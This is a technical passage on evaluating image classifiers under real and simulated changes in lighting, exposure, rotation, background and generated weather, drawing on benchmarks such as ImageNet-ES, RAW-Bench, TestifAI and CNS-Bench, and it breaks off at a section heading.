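Noise is larger relative to the signal when there is less light. If a sensor pixel collects 10,000 photons, the count typically varies by its square root, which is 100, or 1 percent. With a hundredth of the light, the count is 100 and varies by 10, or 10 percent. Dividing the first image's pixel values by 100 in software also produces a dark image, but its noise is still 1 percent.

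Most cameras set the exposure automatically, which can cancel a change in the light. Suppose half the lamps in a corridor go out and a phone compensates by keeping its shutter open for 1/30 of a second instead of 1/60. The photograph is about as bright as before, but a shaking hand smears it over twice the distance. Simulating this change by darkening the original image would test the classifier on a darker photograph than the phone would take, without the added blur.

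### ImageNet-ES

To test real changes in light and exposure, Baek and colleagues built a dark room with a camera, a large screen and two ceiling lamps. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes and photographed each one with the lamps on and off. Half the pictures were for development and half for testing. For the test pictures, they used all 27 combinations of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, and also took five photographs with automatic exposure. The development pictures had 64 manual settings. The collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

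Many of these settings differ from each other by far more than a mild brightness edit would change an image. ISO ranged from 250 to 16,000, shutter time from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second, and aperture from f/16 to f/5. Combined, these ranges mean that the brightest setting records the same scene about 160,000 times as strongly as the darkest. A mild edit that multiplies a middle grey's stored value by 1.25 corresponds to only about 1.6 times as much light. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the photographs lost essential features, so an average over all settings includes pictures that nobody could classify.

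The collection also omits some effects of real light. The camera and the screen stood still, so a slow shutter caused no motion blur. The screen was flat, so it had no nearer or farther parts that could go out of focus and no shadows that moved with the lamp. Baek and colleagues mention as limitations that the setup doesn't capture how light interacts with solid objects and that a screen gives off its own light.

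#### Training on digital changes

One experiment tested whether training on digital changes prepares a classifier for real ones. Baek and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 original development pictures, with several kinds of augmentation. The basic kind changed colours and reduced the number of brightness levels. The strong kind added two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, that alter images more heavily. In some versions, photographs from the dark room replaced half the training images. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures, in percent:

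| Training images | Originals | Digitally corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Photographs of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and mirrored only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic augmentation added | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic and strong augmentation added | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half photographs, no digital augmentation | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half photographs, basic and strong augmentation | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

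Adding strong augmentation to basic augmentation raised accuracy on digitally corrupted images from 51.7 to 57.4 percent but lowered it on the photographs from 50.4 to 49.1 percent. Someone who had only the digital results would have expected the network to do better in the dark room too.

The drop of 1.3 points is too small to show that strong augmentation does harm, since retraining alone shifted the gap between two models by more than 4 points in the 3D experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues. The more reliable finding is that a gain of 5.7 points on digital changes did not carry over to the photographs. Even this may depend on how the network was trained. A ready-made ResNet-50 with both strong methods scored 61.4 percent on photographs at the manual settings, compared with 50.2 percent for an ordinary one. The higher-scoring network had also been trained on more images, so augmentation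 may not explain the whole difference.

Training on photographs from the dark room helped most in the dark room, which is unsurprising because the training and test photographs were made with the same camera and screen. Testing on photographs from another camera would be a fairer test of whether the network had learned to handle exposure changes in general.

#### Automatic and best exposure

Baek and colleagues also tested 11 ready-made models, including these six. The last column gives accuracy at the manual setting that turned out best, which a user could not know in advance. All figures are percentages:

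| Model | Originals | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, strong augmentation | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The gap between the best exposure setting and automatic exposure ranged from 9.9 points for DINOv2-g to 47.9 for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 with the best setting did better than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about 120 times as large.

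Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, but by as much as 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting. The room light was therefore a minor cause of the errors under automatic exposure. Most models were also less accurate under automatic exposure than on average across 27 manual settings, which is odd because some of those settings were extreme. Something else about photographing a screen in a dark room may have reduced accuracy.

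### A replication with different results

A follow-up benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, used printed pictures, which reflect light like most objects. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on plastic banners the size of a sheet of paper and took 192,000 photographs of them under six lighting conditions that varied in strength and direction. Under automatic exposure, 12 model configurations averaged 34.2 percent accuracy on these photographs, compared with 59.8 percent on the photographs of the screen.

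The paper's solution, Lens, photographs a scene at several camera settings and keeps the picture that the classifier is most confident about. On the printed pictures, it raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 59.8 percent. This suggests that automatic exposure, which manufacturers design for human viewers, works poorly for classifiers.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked that conclusion in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. They printed 20 of the 1,000 pictures and photographed them with another camera at five light levels, using the same 27 manual settings. They used four set-ups, combining a small or large print with the lens zoomed out or in. The table compares the results with those for the released photographs of the same 20 pictures, averaged over 12 model configurations. The sizes are for one picture after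 cropping.

| Set-up | Size in pixels | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 278 × 208 | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, zoomed out | 310 × 235 | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 × 635 | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, zoomed out | 1925 × 1435 | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5185 × 3855 | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy by 32 points without any change in the light. Lens outperformed automatic exposure by about 21 points in the released benchmark, but had no advantage in any of the four new set-ups.

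Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause. The released photographs look darker and blurrier than the new ones, so the banners may have lost detail in printing. The camera may also have set its exposure for the white page around the picture, which would leave the picture too dark. Differences in lighting or between the two cameras are also possible causes. The number of pixels explains little of the gap between the released benchmark and the most similar new set-up, because the cropped pictures are nearly the same size.

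The sample has only twenty pictures, so each accounts for 5 percentage points of the score for a given model and light level. The comparison is still informative because every set-up used the same pictures, and these were not unusually hard. The score on them in the released benchmark was 28.4 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for all 1,000. A gap of 25 points or more is hard to attribute to sampling, but the differences of 1 or 2 points between Lens and automatic exposure mean little.

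A pilot with real objects gave a similar result. Yuan and colleagues photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars under three kinds of lighting, including light from behind. Average accuracy was 62.5 percent with automatic exposure and 51.4 percent with Lens. Choosing the best of 288 manual settings for each classifier and scene gave 97.9 percent, but that figure overstates the benefit of exposure control, because a classifier needs only one correct answer in 288 attempts. Each classifier was tested on only 12 scenes, too few to establish how well either method works on real objects.

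The set-up affected the ranking of models less than their average accuracy. Calculated from the scores that Yuan and colleagues publish for each model under automatic exposure, the rank correlation is 0.88 between the released benchmark and the small print, zoomed out, and 0.75 between the small and large prints, both zoomed out. A correlation of 1 means an identical order. The ResNet-50 with strong augmentation moved most, beating the ordinary ResNet-50 by 64 to 20 percent on the small prints but only by 71 to 70 percent on the large ones. The size of the print can therefore affect whether strong augmentation appears to help with real photographs.

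### Simulating light on raw sensor data

A middle option is to change the sensor's unprocessed readings, which many cameras and phones can save as a raw file. Raw values are proportional to the light, unlike the values in an ordinary image, so halving them correctly simulates half the light. The tester can then add the noise a real sensor would produce and process the result as usual.

Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, use this approach in a benchmark called RAW-Bench, which simulates 17 types of disturbance. For low light, the new raw value y is:

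y = l × x + noise, where the noise has a variance of r² + s × l × x

Here x is the original raw value, and l is the factor that multiplies the light. To darken a picture, l is chosen at random between 0.05 and 0.4. For overexposure, l lies between 3.5 and 5. The constant r sets the noise from reading out the sensor, and s sets the noise from the random arrival of light. With a tenth of the light, the picture's values fall to a tenth, but the arrival noise falls only to about a third, so the noise becomes more visible, as in a real dark photograph.

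The published results are for finding objects and for labelling every pixel in a scene, not for classifying whole images. Cui and colleagues trained an object detector on normal raw images and then tested it on altered ones. Its score on a scale from 0 to 100 was:

| Normal | Sensor noise | Overexposure | Low light | Motion blur | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 57.9 | 38.0 |

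Both kinds of blur hurt performance more than low light did. The strengths of the changes are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that testing brightness alone is not enough, because a camera that compensates for low light with a slow shutter or a wide aperture can blur the image. The most harmful change may differ by task. For the network that labels every pixel, low light lowered the score from 57.6 to 29.7, while motion blur lowered it only to 52.2.

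Researchers can also use raw data to test how a classifier responds to different cameras' software. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) processed the same raw recordings in twelve ways, varying how the software reconstructs colour, sharpens the image and removes noise. They call an image physically faithful if the given processing could have produced it from some raw recording. Editing a finished image may produce a picture that no camera would.

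The method requires raw files because software can only approximate them from a finished image. Oala and colleagues say their simulation covers the processing but not the effects of the lens, aperture or ISO setting. RAW-Bench adds noise and blur, but its low-light formula dims the whole picture evenly and leaves every shadow in place. Simulating a moved lamp requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) simulates the scene, lens and sensor together, and finds that the size of the sensor's pixels affects how well a network transfers to another camera.

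### Matching a digital test to real light

Digital tests are much cheaper than photography, so it is worth finding out when they give the same answer. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for street scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They compared the scores of many models on digitally altered images with their scores on photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The models labelled every pixel. These are the correlations between the two sets of scores:

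| Digital change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that average performance across many digital changes reliably predicts performance in real conditions. The brightness test alone, however, was a poor predictor of performance at night. The two were an unlikely match, since the brightness change in this standard set makes images brighter, while night scenes are darker and contain headlights and deep shadows. A digital change therefore may not represent the real condition it resembles.

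The simulated and real brightness changes also need to match in strength. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the same severity number can mean very different visible changes across datasets, and studies with real cameras often lack a standard scale. Measuring the light in the photographs avoids both problems.

For the office-building app, the developer could proceed as follows:

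1. Put 100 real objects, one at a time, in front of a phone on a stand, with a plain grey card at the edge of the picture. Real objects avoid the loss of detail that comes with prints.
2. Photograph each object under good light, then at several lower light levels and with the lamp on the other side. At each step, take one photograph with the exposure locked and one with automatic exposure, and save the raw files.
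3. Check accuracy under good light first. If it is already much lower than on the pilot users' photographs, something in the set-up is causing errors, and the developer should fix that before dimming the lamps.
4. Read the grey card's pixel value in each dimmed photograph, and darken the well-lit photograph until its card has the same value. With the exposure locked, half the light might lower the card from 128 to about 92, which corresponds to multiplying the stored values by 0.72.
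5. Run every available version of the classifier on the real and the digitally darkened photographs. Compare the accuracy at each light level, and check whether both tests rank the versions in the same order.
6. Repeat the test with a second phone and from another distance. If the ranking changes, the first result may have come from the set-up.

With automatic exposure, the card's value may hardly change, so the matching digital setting is close to zero. Any loss of accuracy then comes from noise, shadows or an exposure that suits the background better than the object. The stand prevents blur from a shaking hand, so the developer should also take some handheld photographs. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) makes a related comparison between photographs taken at 27 controlled camera settings and automatic photographs with and without digital changes to hue, saturation and brightness.

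Suppose version 2.1 correctly classifies 95 percent of the digitally darkened copies and 93 percent of the photographs taken in dimmed light, while version 2.2 correctly classifies 97 percent of the copies but only 84 percent of the photographs. If a paired comparison on the photographs shows that the 9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the developer should choose version 2.1 because it does better on real changes in light.

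If the rankings agree, the developer can use the digital test for routine checks within the light levels covered. Agreement among four or five versions is weak evidence, because so few versions can easily rank the same by chance. A version that is better on ordinary photographs will also tend to lead in both tests, so the developer should compare how much accuracy each version loses as well as its final score.

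## Variation that one number cannot describe

Varying one index variable at a time, such as angle or brightness, does not cover all the ways pictures can differ. A user of the office-building app may tilt the phone in a dark corridor, which changes the picture's angle and brightness together. The mug in the picture may also stand on a patterned carpet instead of a desk, a change that no index variable describes.

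### Changes that occur together

The app's rotation test has 31 angles and its brightness test has 15 settings, which makes 465 combinations. Separate sweeps cover only 45 of them, because they test every angle at normal brightness and every brightness setting without rotation.

The results for those 45 do not determine the results for the other 420. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 percent of photographs tilted by 20 degrees and on 80 percent of photographs darkened by 30 percent. If the photographs it gets wrong with both changes are exactly those it gets wrong with at least one change alone, its accuracy on the combination is between 70 and 80 percent. It is 80 percent if every photograph that fails when tilted also fails when darkened, and 70 percent if no photograph fails both ways.

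Combining rotation with a brightness change can also cause errors that neither causes alone. A classifier might recognise a mug by either its handle or its printed logo. Tilting makes the handle look unfamiliar and darkness hides the logo, so the classifier still recognises the mug after either change but not after both. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that works in fog or with motion blur, but fails when the two occur together.

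The order of the edits can also affect the result. Rotating a picture leaves black corners, which turn dark grey if the tester then adds 64 to every pixel. If the tester brightens the picture before rotating it, the corners stay black.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of changes. Three changes with six levels each, including zero, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One of these leaves the image unchanged, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. If the order in which the changes are applied matters, each pair has 2 possible orders and each triple has 6, so the total is 1 + 15 + 150 + 750 = 916. If order does not matter, four changes give 1,296 combinations and six give 46,656.

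With only two kinds of change, the tester can usually run the whole grid. The app's 465 combinations and 3,000 photographs require about 1.4 million predictions, which take 23 minutes at 1,000 per second. Making the altered copies may take longer. In one task that Arif and colleagues tested, altering small pictures of digits took 77 times as long as classifying them.

### Predicting combinations with TestifAI

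For larger numbers of changes, the tester can use TestifAI, which Arif and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses the changes and their levels.
2. The program tests every combination with at most two changes. For three changes at six levels, that is 91 of the 216 tests. It classifies the images in batches of 100 and stops early once the accuracy has levelled off.
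3. It trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on the results. Each training example consists of the levels applied to an image and whether the model classified that image correctly.
4. The forest predicts the accuracy for the 125 combinations of three changes. The tester can then look up any region, such as all tests with strong blur and weak brightening.

#### The independence check

If the changes acted independently, the tester could multiply the separate accuracies and would not need the forest. In the paper's example, a model's accuracy is 0.9 under one change, 0.8 under another and 0.7 under a third. With independent changes, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three.

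Arif and colleagues propose checking this on the 75 pairs with a chi-squared test. If p is the accuracy that multiplication predicts for a pair, q is the measured accuracy and N is the number of images, then:

χ² = Σ (q − p)² / (p × (1 − p) / N)

The sum includes all the pairs tested. If the changes are independent, each pair adds about 1 on average, so a total far above 75 is evidence against independence.

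With many images, the test detects differences too small to matter. Suppose every pair has a predicted accuracy of 0.72 and a measured accuracy of 0.71. With 10,000 images, the total is about 370, which is large enough to reject independence even though multiplication was off by only one percentage point. The tester should look at the size of the differences as well as the test result.

Multiplying the scores for separate changes also counts the model's ordinary errors more than once. The object detector in the study was right 82.2 percent of the time on unaltered driving scenes. It would also score 82.2 percent under each of two changes that had no effect, and multiplying these scores would wrongly predict 67.6 percent for both changes together. To avoid this, the tester can divide each score by the accuracy on unaltered images, multiply the results together, and then multiply by the unaltered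 accuracy.

Even if all the pairs look independent, the triples may not be. For example, a classifier might be able to recognise a mug by its handle, logo or colour alone. If three changes each remove one of these clues, the classifier passes every test with one or two changes and fails when all three occur. Arif and colleagues think triples are likely to be independent in realistic cases when all the pairs are, but they acknowledge that their method can go wrong when a failure needs three changes at once.

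#### How accurate the predictions were

The evaluation covered five tasks: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs, and pairs of written questions that may or may not have the same meaning. The reported aggregate error was below 7 percent, and the reported saving was 60 to 80 percent of the model runs. Leaving out the triples saves 58 percent. Stopping early raised the saving to 62–83 percent on the four image tasks but saved nothing more on the questions.

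For single combinations, over 90 percent of the errors were within 10 percentage points. This figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it includes the 91 combinations the forest trained on. The region where all three changes are at level 3 or above is a harder test, because none of its 27 combinations were in the training data. The largest error in the average accuracy for that region was 10.9 points.

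The forest is particularly weak in such regions because it predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one measured for a pair. In the example with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, independent changes would give accuracies of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the pairs. If these are the harshest levels tested, the forest's prediction for all three changes is at least 0.56, although the true value is 0.504. A tester should therefore measure a few of the harshest triples directly. Arif and colleagues also found that adding some triples to the training data improved the predictions.

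None of the five tasks included rotation. The closest change was shearing, which slants a picture. The results support the general approach, but a tester who combines rotation with other changes should check some of the predictions.

With three changes and a fast classifier, running all 216 tests is simpler and avoids prediction error. TestifAI becomes more useful as the number of changes grows. With four changes at six levels each, tests that combine at most two changes cover 171 of the 1,296 combinations. With six changes, they cover 406 of 46,656.

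### When multiplication is enough

A separate experiment with rotation suggests that multiplication can work well. Abbas and Deny, whose 38 networks had trouble with objects in unusual poses, also rotated their computer-modelled objects about all three axes at once and made them smaller. They placed every object on a grey background so that scenery could not affect the result.

Rotating the objects about three axes instead of one lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 percentage points. When the objects were also smaller, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for ordinary poses, and the best network scored about 75 percent. For most networks, this combined accuracy was close to the product of the accuracy for rotation alone and the accuracy for reduced size alone.

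If this rule holds more widely, many changes that each seem harmless can together cause a serious problem. A classifier that scores 95 percent under each of ten changes would score about 60 percent under all ten combined. Abbas and Deny leave open whether the rule extends to more changes, such as shifts or the removal of texture.

The product is a sensible first estimate for two changes that affect different aspects of an image, such as angle and size. It is less suitable for brightness and contrast, which both alter pixel values and can cause clipping. In either case, the tester can measure a few pairs and switch to a method like TestifAI if the estimates are poor.

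#### Searching for the worst combination

These predictions all concern average accuracy at a given combination. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary search to look for the most harmful combination. The search covers ten kinds of change, among them brightness, contrast and separate adjustments to red, green and blue. Counting each strength as a separate edit gives 211 edits, and so about 9.4 million possible chains of three.

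The search starts with ten random chains of edits and measures the model's accuracy under each. It favours the chains that lower accuracy the most, swaps parts between them, replaces some edits at random and repeats the process. Unlike the grid search for rotations, it applies the same chain to every image, so it finds conditions that lower the model's overall accuracy.

On MNIST digits, the networks' accuracy fell from 99.3 percent to an average of 16.0 percent under the worst of 10,000 random chains. The evolutionary search lowered it to 12.2 percent with only 1,000 chains. Most random chains reduced accuracy far less, so a small random sample could easily have missed these large drops.

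Volpi and Murino chose edits that should preserve the content, but they did not check whether the digits remained readable. It is somewhat reassuring that networks trained on harmful chains still scored about 98 percent when the search ran again, because the altered digits must have kept enough information to be identified.

#### Checking that the label survives a combination

Two changes that each preserve a picture's label, such as strong blur and strong darkening, can make the picture unreadable when applied together. The label-preserving range for a combination of changes therefore cannot be found by just combining their separate ranges.

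Arif and colleagues estimate image quality with the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which compares features of the altered images with features of the originals. A lower value means a closer match. The tester can exclude combinations of changes whose KID is above a chosen limit. TestifAI can also predict the KID of larger combinations from single changes and pairs.

Adding up the levels is a poor substitute. In the driving scenes, levels of 1, 1, 3 and 5 gave a KID of 0.044, while levels of 1, 4, 5 and 0 gave 0.088. Both sets add up to 10, but Arif and colleagues judged only the first combination likely to be valid. KID is not reliable either, because CIFAR-10 images with the same KID could be recognisable or unrecognisable. For the app, showing volunteers the darkest pictures at the steepest tilts would settle more directly whether they are still recognisable.

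### Changes without a natural scale

Levels and combinations work only for what Liao calls definable variation, meaning variation that another tester can quantify, repeat exactly and apply in the same way to every image.

One number cannot describe a change of background, such as replacing a desk with a carpet. The tester can't say whether this change is larger than replacing the desk with a lawn, or produce a background halfway between desk and carpet. Testing on random backgrounds avoids the problem and gives an overall failure rate, but it does not show whether the classifier fails in likely places, such as another office, or in unlikely ones, such as the open sea.

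A variance matrix, which compares a model's responses at every pair of settings, also needs an order. If the tester lists the backgrounds in folder order, sorting the folder differently changes the pattern even though the model has not changed.

### Testing backgrounds step by step

*Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* introduced a method for putting backgrounds in order, and Liao's thesis develops it further. The idea is to measure how closely the things in a new scene are associated with those in the original picture:

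1. **Find keywords.** A program that recognises scenes and objects lists what it finds in each original picture and in a collection of 20,000 background scenes. For one picture it found only "sky" and "tree".
2. **Link the keywords.** A second program counts which keywords occur together. The strength of the link from a to b is the share of pictures with a that also contain b. The strength depends on direction, since most pictures of boats contain water but few pictures of water contain a boat.
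3. **Expand the list.** Following the links from "sky" and "tree" adds words such as "earth", "field road", "botanical garden" and "water". Each further round adds more distant words.
4. **Choose the scenes.** The tester selects 32 scenes for each picture with the help of the expanded list. Scenes that already contain an object from one of the tested classes are unsuitable, because the model might name that object instead.
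5. **Replace the background.** Software cuts out the object, pastes it into each scene and blends the edges.
6. **Measure the distance.** The distance between the original picture and a new scene depends on the path between their keywords, either on the number of links or on their combined strength.
7. **Build the matrix.** Each pair of test images gives a point whose two coordinates are the images' distances from the original. The value at that point is the difference between the model's responses to the two images.

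The distances are not regularly spaced, so the points are scattered unevenly. The method fills a regular grid by averaging the points around each cell, giving nearer points more weight. For example, if one point has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 0.3, the cell's value is (0.18 + 0.18) / 1.2 = 0.30. The method also makes an estimate from the nearest points so that no cell stays empty.

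This averaging may also hide a severe failure caused by a single background, so the tester should keep a list of failures for each scene alongside the matrix.

#### Results for 250 models

Liao trained 250 models to recognise nine classes of object. Their accuracy averaged 91.9 percent on ordinary pictures, but their worst-case accuracy across replacement backgrounds averaged only 28.8 percent. Each picture had 32 of these backgrounds, which gave a model many opportunities to fail.

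Three professionals judged the models from the plots and matrices. By majority, they rated 62 as invariant, 70 as borderline and 118 as variant. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa between 0.59 and 0.65 for each pair. A random forest trained on features of the matrices matched the majority for 79.7 percent of models, compared with 64.4 percent for worst-case accuracy. As with rotation, these percentages measure only agreement with the annotators.

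Liao also compared several ways of choosing the scenes. Diversity is the share of the network's units that the test images activated, and agreement is a kappa for the annotators' verdicts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

| Choice of scenes | Diversity | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.681 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| Most similar to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 | 0.232 |
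| Spread evenly over distances | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.591 |
| Keywords matched with CLIP | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Linked keywords | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.650 |

Randomly chosen scenes were varied, but the patterns changed from run to run and the annotators often disagreed. Choosing only the most similar scenes gave more stable patterns and more agreement, but less variety. Linked keywords best balanced diversity and agreement, although their lead over matching with CLIP is small and may depend on weighting the two equally.

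#### The order depends on another model

The order of the backgrounds depends on the recognition program and the image collection, whereas a rotation of 20 degrees is larger than one of 10 degrees whatever software the tester uses. If the program fails to detect a river, or the collection contains few offices, the distances change, and so does the matrix of the model under test.

Liao's data indicate how far such judgements can differ from people's. Three annotators looked at 30,000 sets of three scenes and decided which of two scenes was closer to the third. They agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.947. The best existing model matched their choices on new scenes 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Combining eight models that Liao trained on different kinds of scene raised this to 84.7 percent.

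The annotators had excluded about 14 percent of the sets because both scenes seemed irrelevant, so the remaining choices were comparatively clear. The models in this experiment compared whole images without using linked keywords, which might work better or worse.

If a classifier calls a mug a vase on a patterned carpet, it has made a mistake even if the carpet is in the wrong place in the matrix. But an error in the order does undermine a claim such as "the model fails only on unlikely backgrounds". Before making such a claim, the tester should repeat the ordering with a different similarity model and ask people to check a sample.

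Pasting can also cause errors unrelated to the scene, because the object keeps its old lighting and may have rough edges. A useful control is to paste the mug onto another photograph of the same desk. If the classifier fails there too, the pasting is at least partly responsible.

### Rendering a scene from a 3D model

A rendering program computes a picture from the shapes of objects and the positions of the camera and lights. The tester can turn an object by exactly 20 degrees, move it twice as far away or shift a lamp without changing the rest of the scene.

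The program's input specifies which object is in the picture, but the picture may not show enough of it for anyone to recognise. Abbas and Deny handled this partly by eye. They discarded 3D models that produced unrealistic pictures before running their check with ResNet-50. For the size test, they moved each object away from the camera until they could barely recognise it. This limit is reasonable, but it depends on the experimenters' judgement.

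The main obstacle is the shortage of good 3D models. Some conditions, such as snow settling on an animal's fur, are also difficult to render. Image generators can produce such scenes without a 3D model.

### Generating a graded series of images

Liao decided against using image generators to replace backgrounds. The generator sometimes added objects from the tested classes, such as a fish in the sea or an insect on a flower, and could take hours to produce a single image. Newer methods give the tester more control over the strength of a change, but unwanted content is still a problem.

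Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, created graded versions of 14 changes, including snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style. They used a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text description. The method works as follows:

1. Adjust the generator so that its pictures of each class resemble those in ImageNet.
2. For each class and each change, train a small set of additional weights that moves the result from, say, "a dog" towards "a dog in heavy snow".
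3. Multiply these additional weights by a number s before adding them to the generator. At zero the picture has no added snow, and larger values add more.
4. Start from the same random noise each time, and leave out the additional weights during the first quarter of the steps. This largely preserves the layout while the appearance changes.

The resulting collection has 192,168 images in 100 classes. The number s is an index with no physical unit. Each class has its own additional weights, so s = 2 may produce more snow around a dog than around a car.

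#### What the graded images revealed

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could depend on the strength of the image change. When the change was in painting style, the vision transformer ViT did best at low strengths but fell behind other models at high ones. A test at a single strength would have missed this change in ranking.

Failures under snow increased gradually, while many failures under cartoon style appeared suddenly at a strength of about 1.5. The sudden failures may occur because ImageNet has a "comic book" class. Labeling a cartoon dog "comic book" is arguably correct, so the tester should count such answers separately.

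Images with generated weather were also easier to classify than photographs of real weather. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs stayed at about 95 percent accuracy up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined, but even at a strength of 3 it did better than on real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality. The generated weather may also have been too mild.

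#### How the images are checked

A strong change to a picture of a dog can turn the dog into something else or bury it in snow. Dünkel and colleagues therefore apply four automatic checks to every image. Two use CLIP to compare the image with text descriptions of the class, and two compare it with the unchanged image using features from CLIP and DINOv2. They discard the image if at least two checks indicate that it no longer shows the class.

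On images that people had labelled, this filter removed 88 percent of those that no longer showed their class and 12 percent of those that still did. A filter that compared images only with the text removed 90 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second. Wrongly removed images tend to be difficult, so removing them makes classifiers look better than they are. In a user study of the filtered collection, about 1 percent of the images did not show the right class.

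The filters were not trained on ImageNet, since such filters might discard the images on which ImageNet classifiers fail. Filtering with CLIP and DINOv2 could still favour models related to them. In a comparison of training methods, the best result came from a network trained with an earlier version of DINO. This may reflect a real advantage, but the evidence would be more convincing if the comparison were repeated on images that only people had checked.

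*Kontinuous Kontext* (2025), which describes a tool for editing pictures at adjustable strength, gives an idea of how often generated series go wrong. The tool's developers created training data by generating a full edit and then filling in the intermediate strengths. They filtered 110,000 series down to 64,000, partly because some contained incomplete objects or sudden jumps. The filters measured distances between images, which can show a jump but not whether the label is still correct.

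A more detailed check is possible when a model labels every pixel. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) first tests whether the whole image changed in the direction the text specified. It then runs a separate segmentation model and ignores pixels where that model's error is more than twice, or less than half, a reference value. A narrower range would remove more faulty areas, but also more of the difficult areas that the benchmark is meant to test.

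Even when a generated image still matches its label, the cause of a classifier's failure can be uncertain. Dünkel and colleagues warn that a generator asked to add snow may also change other things, because of associations in its training data. If snowy pictures tend to have darker skies, the classifier may be reacting to the sky rather than the snow.

For the app, real photographs avoid most of these difficulties. The developer can take 500 pictures by photographing the same 50 objects on ten surfaces around the building, with the phone on a stand and the lighting as constant as possible. The surfaces don't have to be put in any order if the developer reports accuracy for each one. Generated images are more useful for conditions that the developer cannot easily photograph. A person should check a sample of them at every strength before anyone relies on the scores.

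## Whether a good score predicts performance on new images

An invariance test uses edited copies of the developer's photographs, but users of the office-building app will take new pictures of other mugs in other rooms. A difference from the training images is called a natural shift if it occurs in new, unedited pictures, and a synthetic shift if someone produced it by editing existing ones. The developer therefore needs to know how well a good score on synthetic shifts predicts accuracy under natural ones.

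### Training on the tested change

The easiest way to raise the score is to train on the change that the test uses. Engstrom and colleagues did this with rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts. In one version, they applied a random rotation and shift to each training image. In another, they trained on the worst of ten random settings for each image, which made training take about six times as long. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent:

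| Images tested | Ordinary training | Random rotations and shifts | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, originals | 92.62 | 90.02 | 91.34 |
| CIFAR-10, one random setting | 60.93 | 90.92 | 92.35 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 775 settings | 2.80 | 58.90 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet, originals | 75.96 | 65.96 | 76.14 |
| ImageNet, one random setting | 63.39 | 68.60 | 73.19 |
| ImageNet, worst of 775 settings | 31.42 | 32.90 | 52.76 |

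Random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy from 3 to 59 percent on CIFAR-10, but only from 31 to 33 percent on ImageNet, where accuracy on the original pictures fell by 10 points. Testing each ImageNet picture at one random setting would have shown only an improvement, from 63 to 69 percent. The augmented network did better on changed pictures than on originals, probably because its training included hardly any upright pictures.

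Training on the worst of ten settings worked much better on ImageNet and did not lower ordinary accuracy. However, all these tests used the same kinds of rotation and shift as the training, so they do not show whether the networks learned to handle rotation in general.

### Categories that the network never saw rotated

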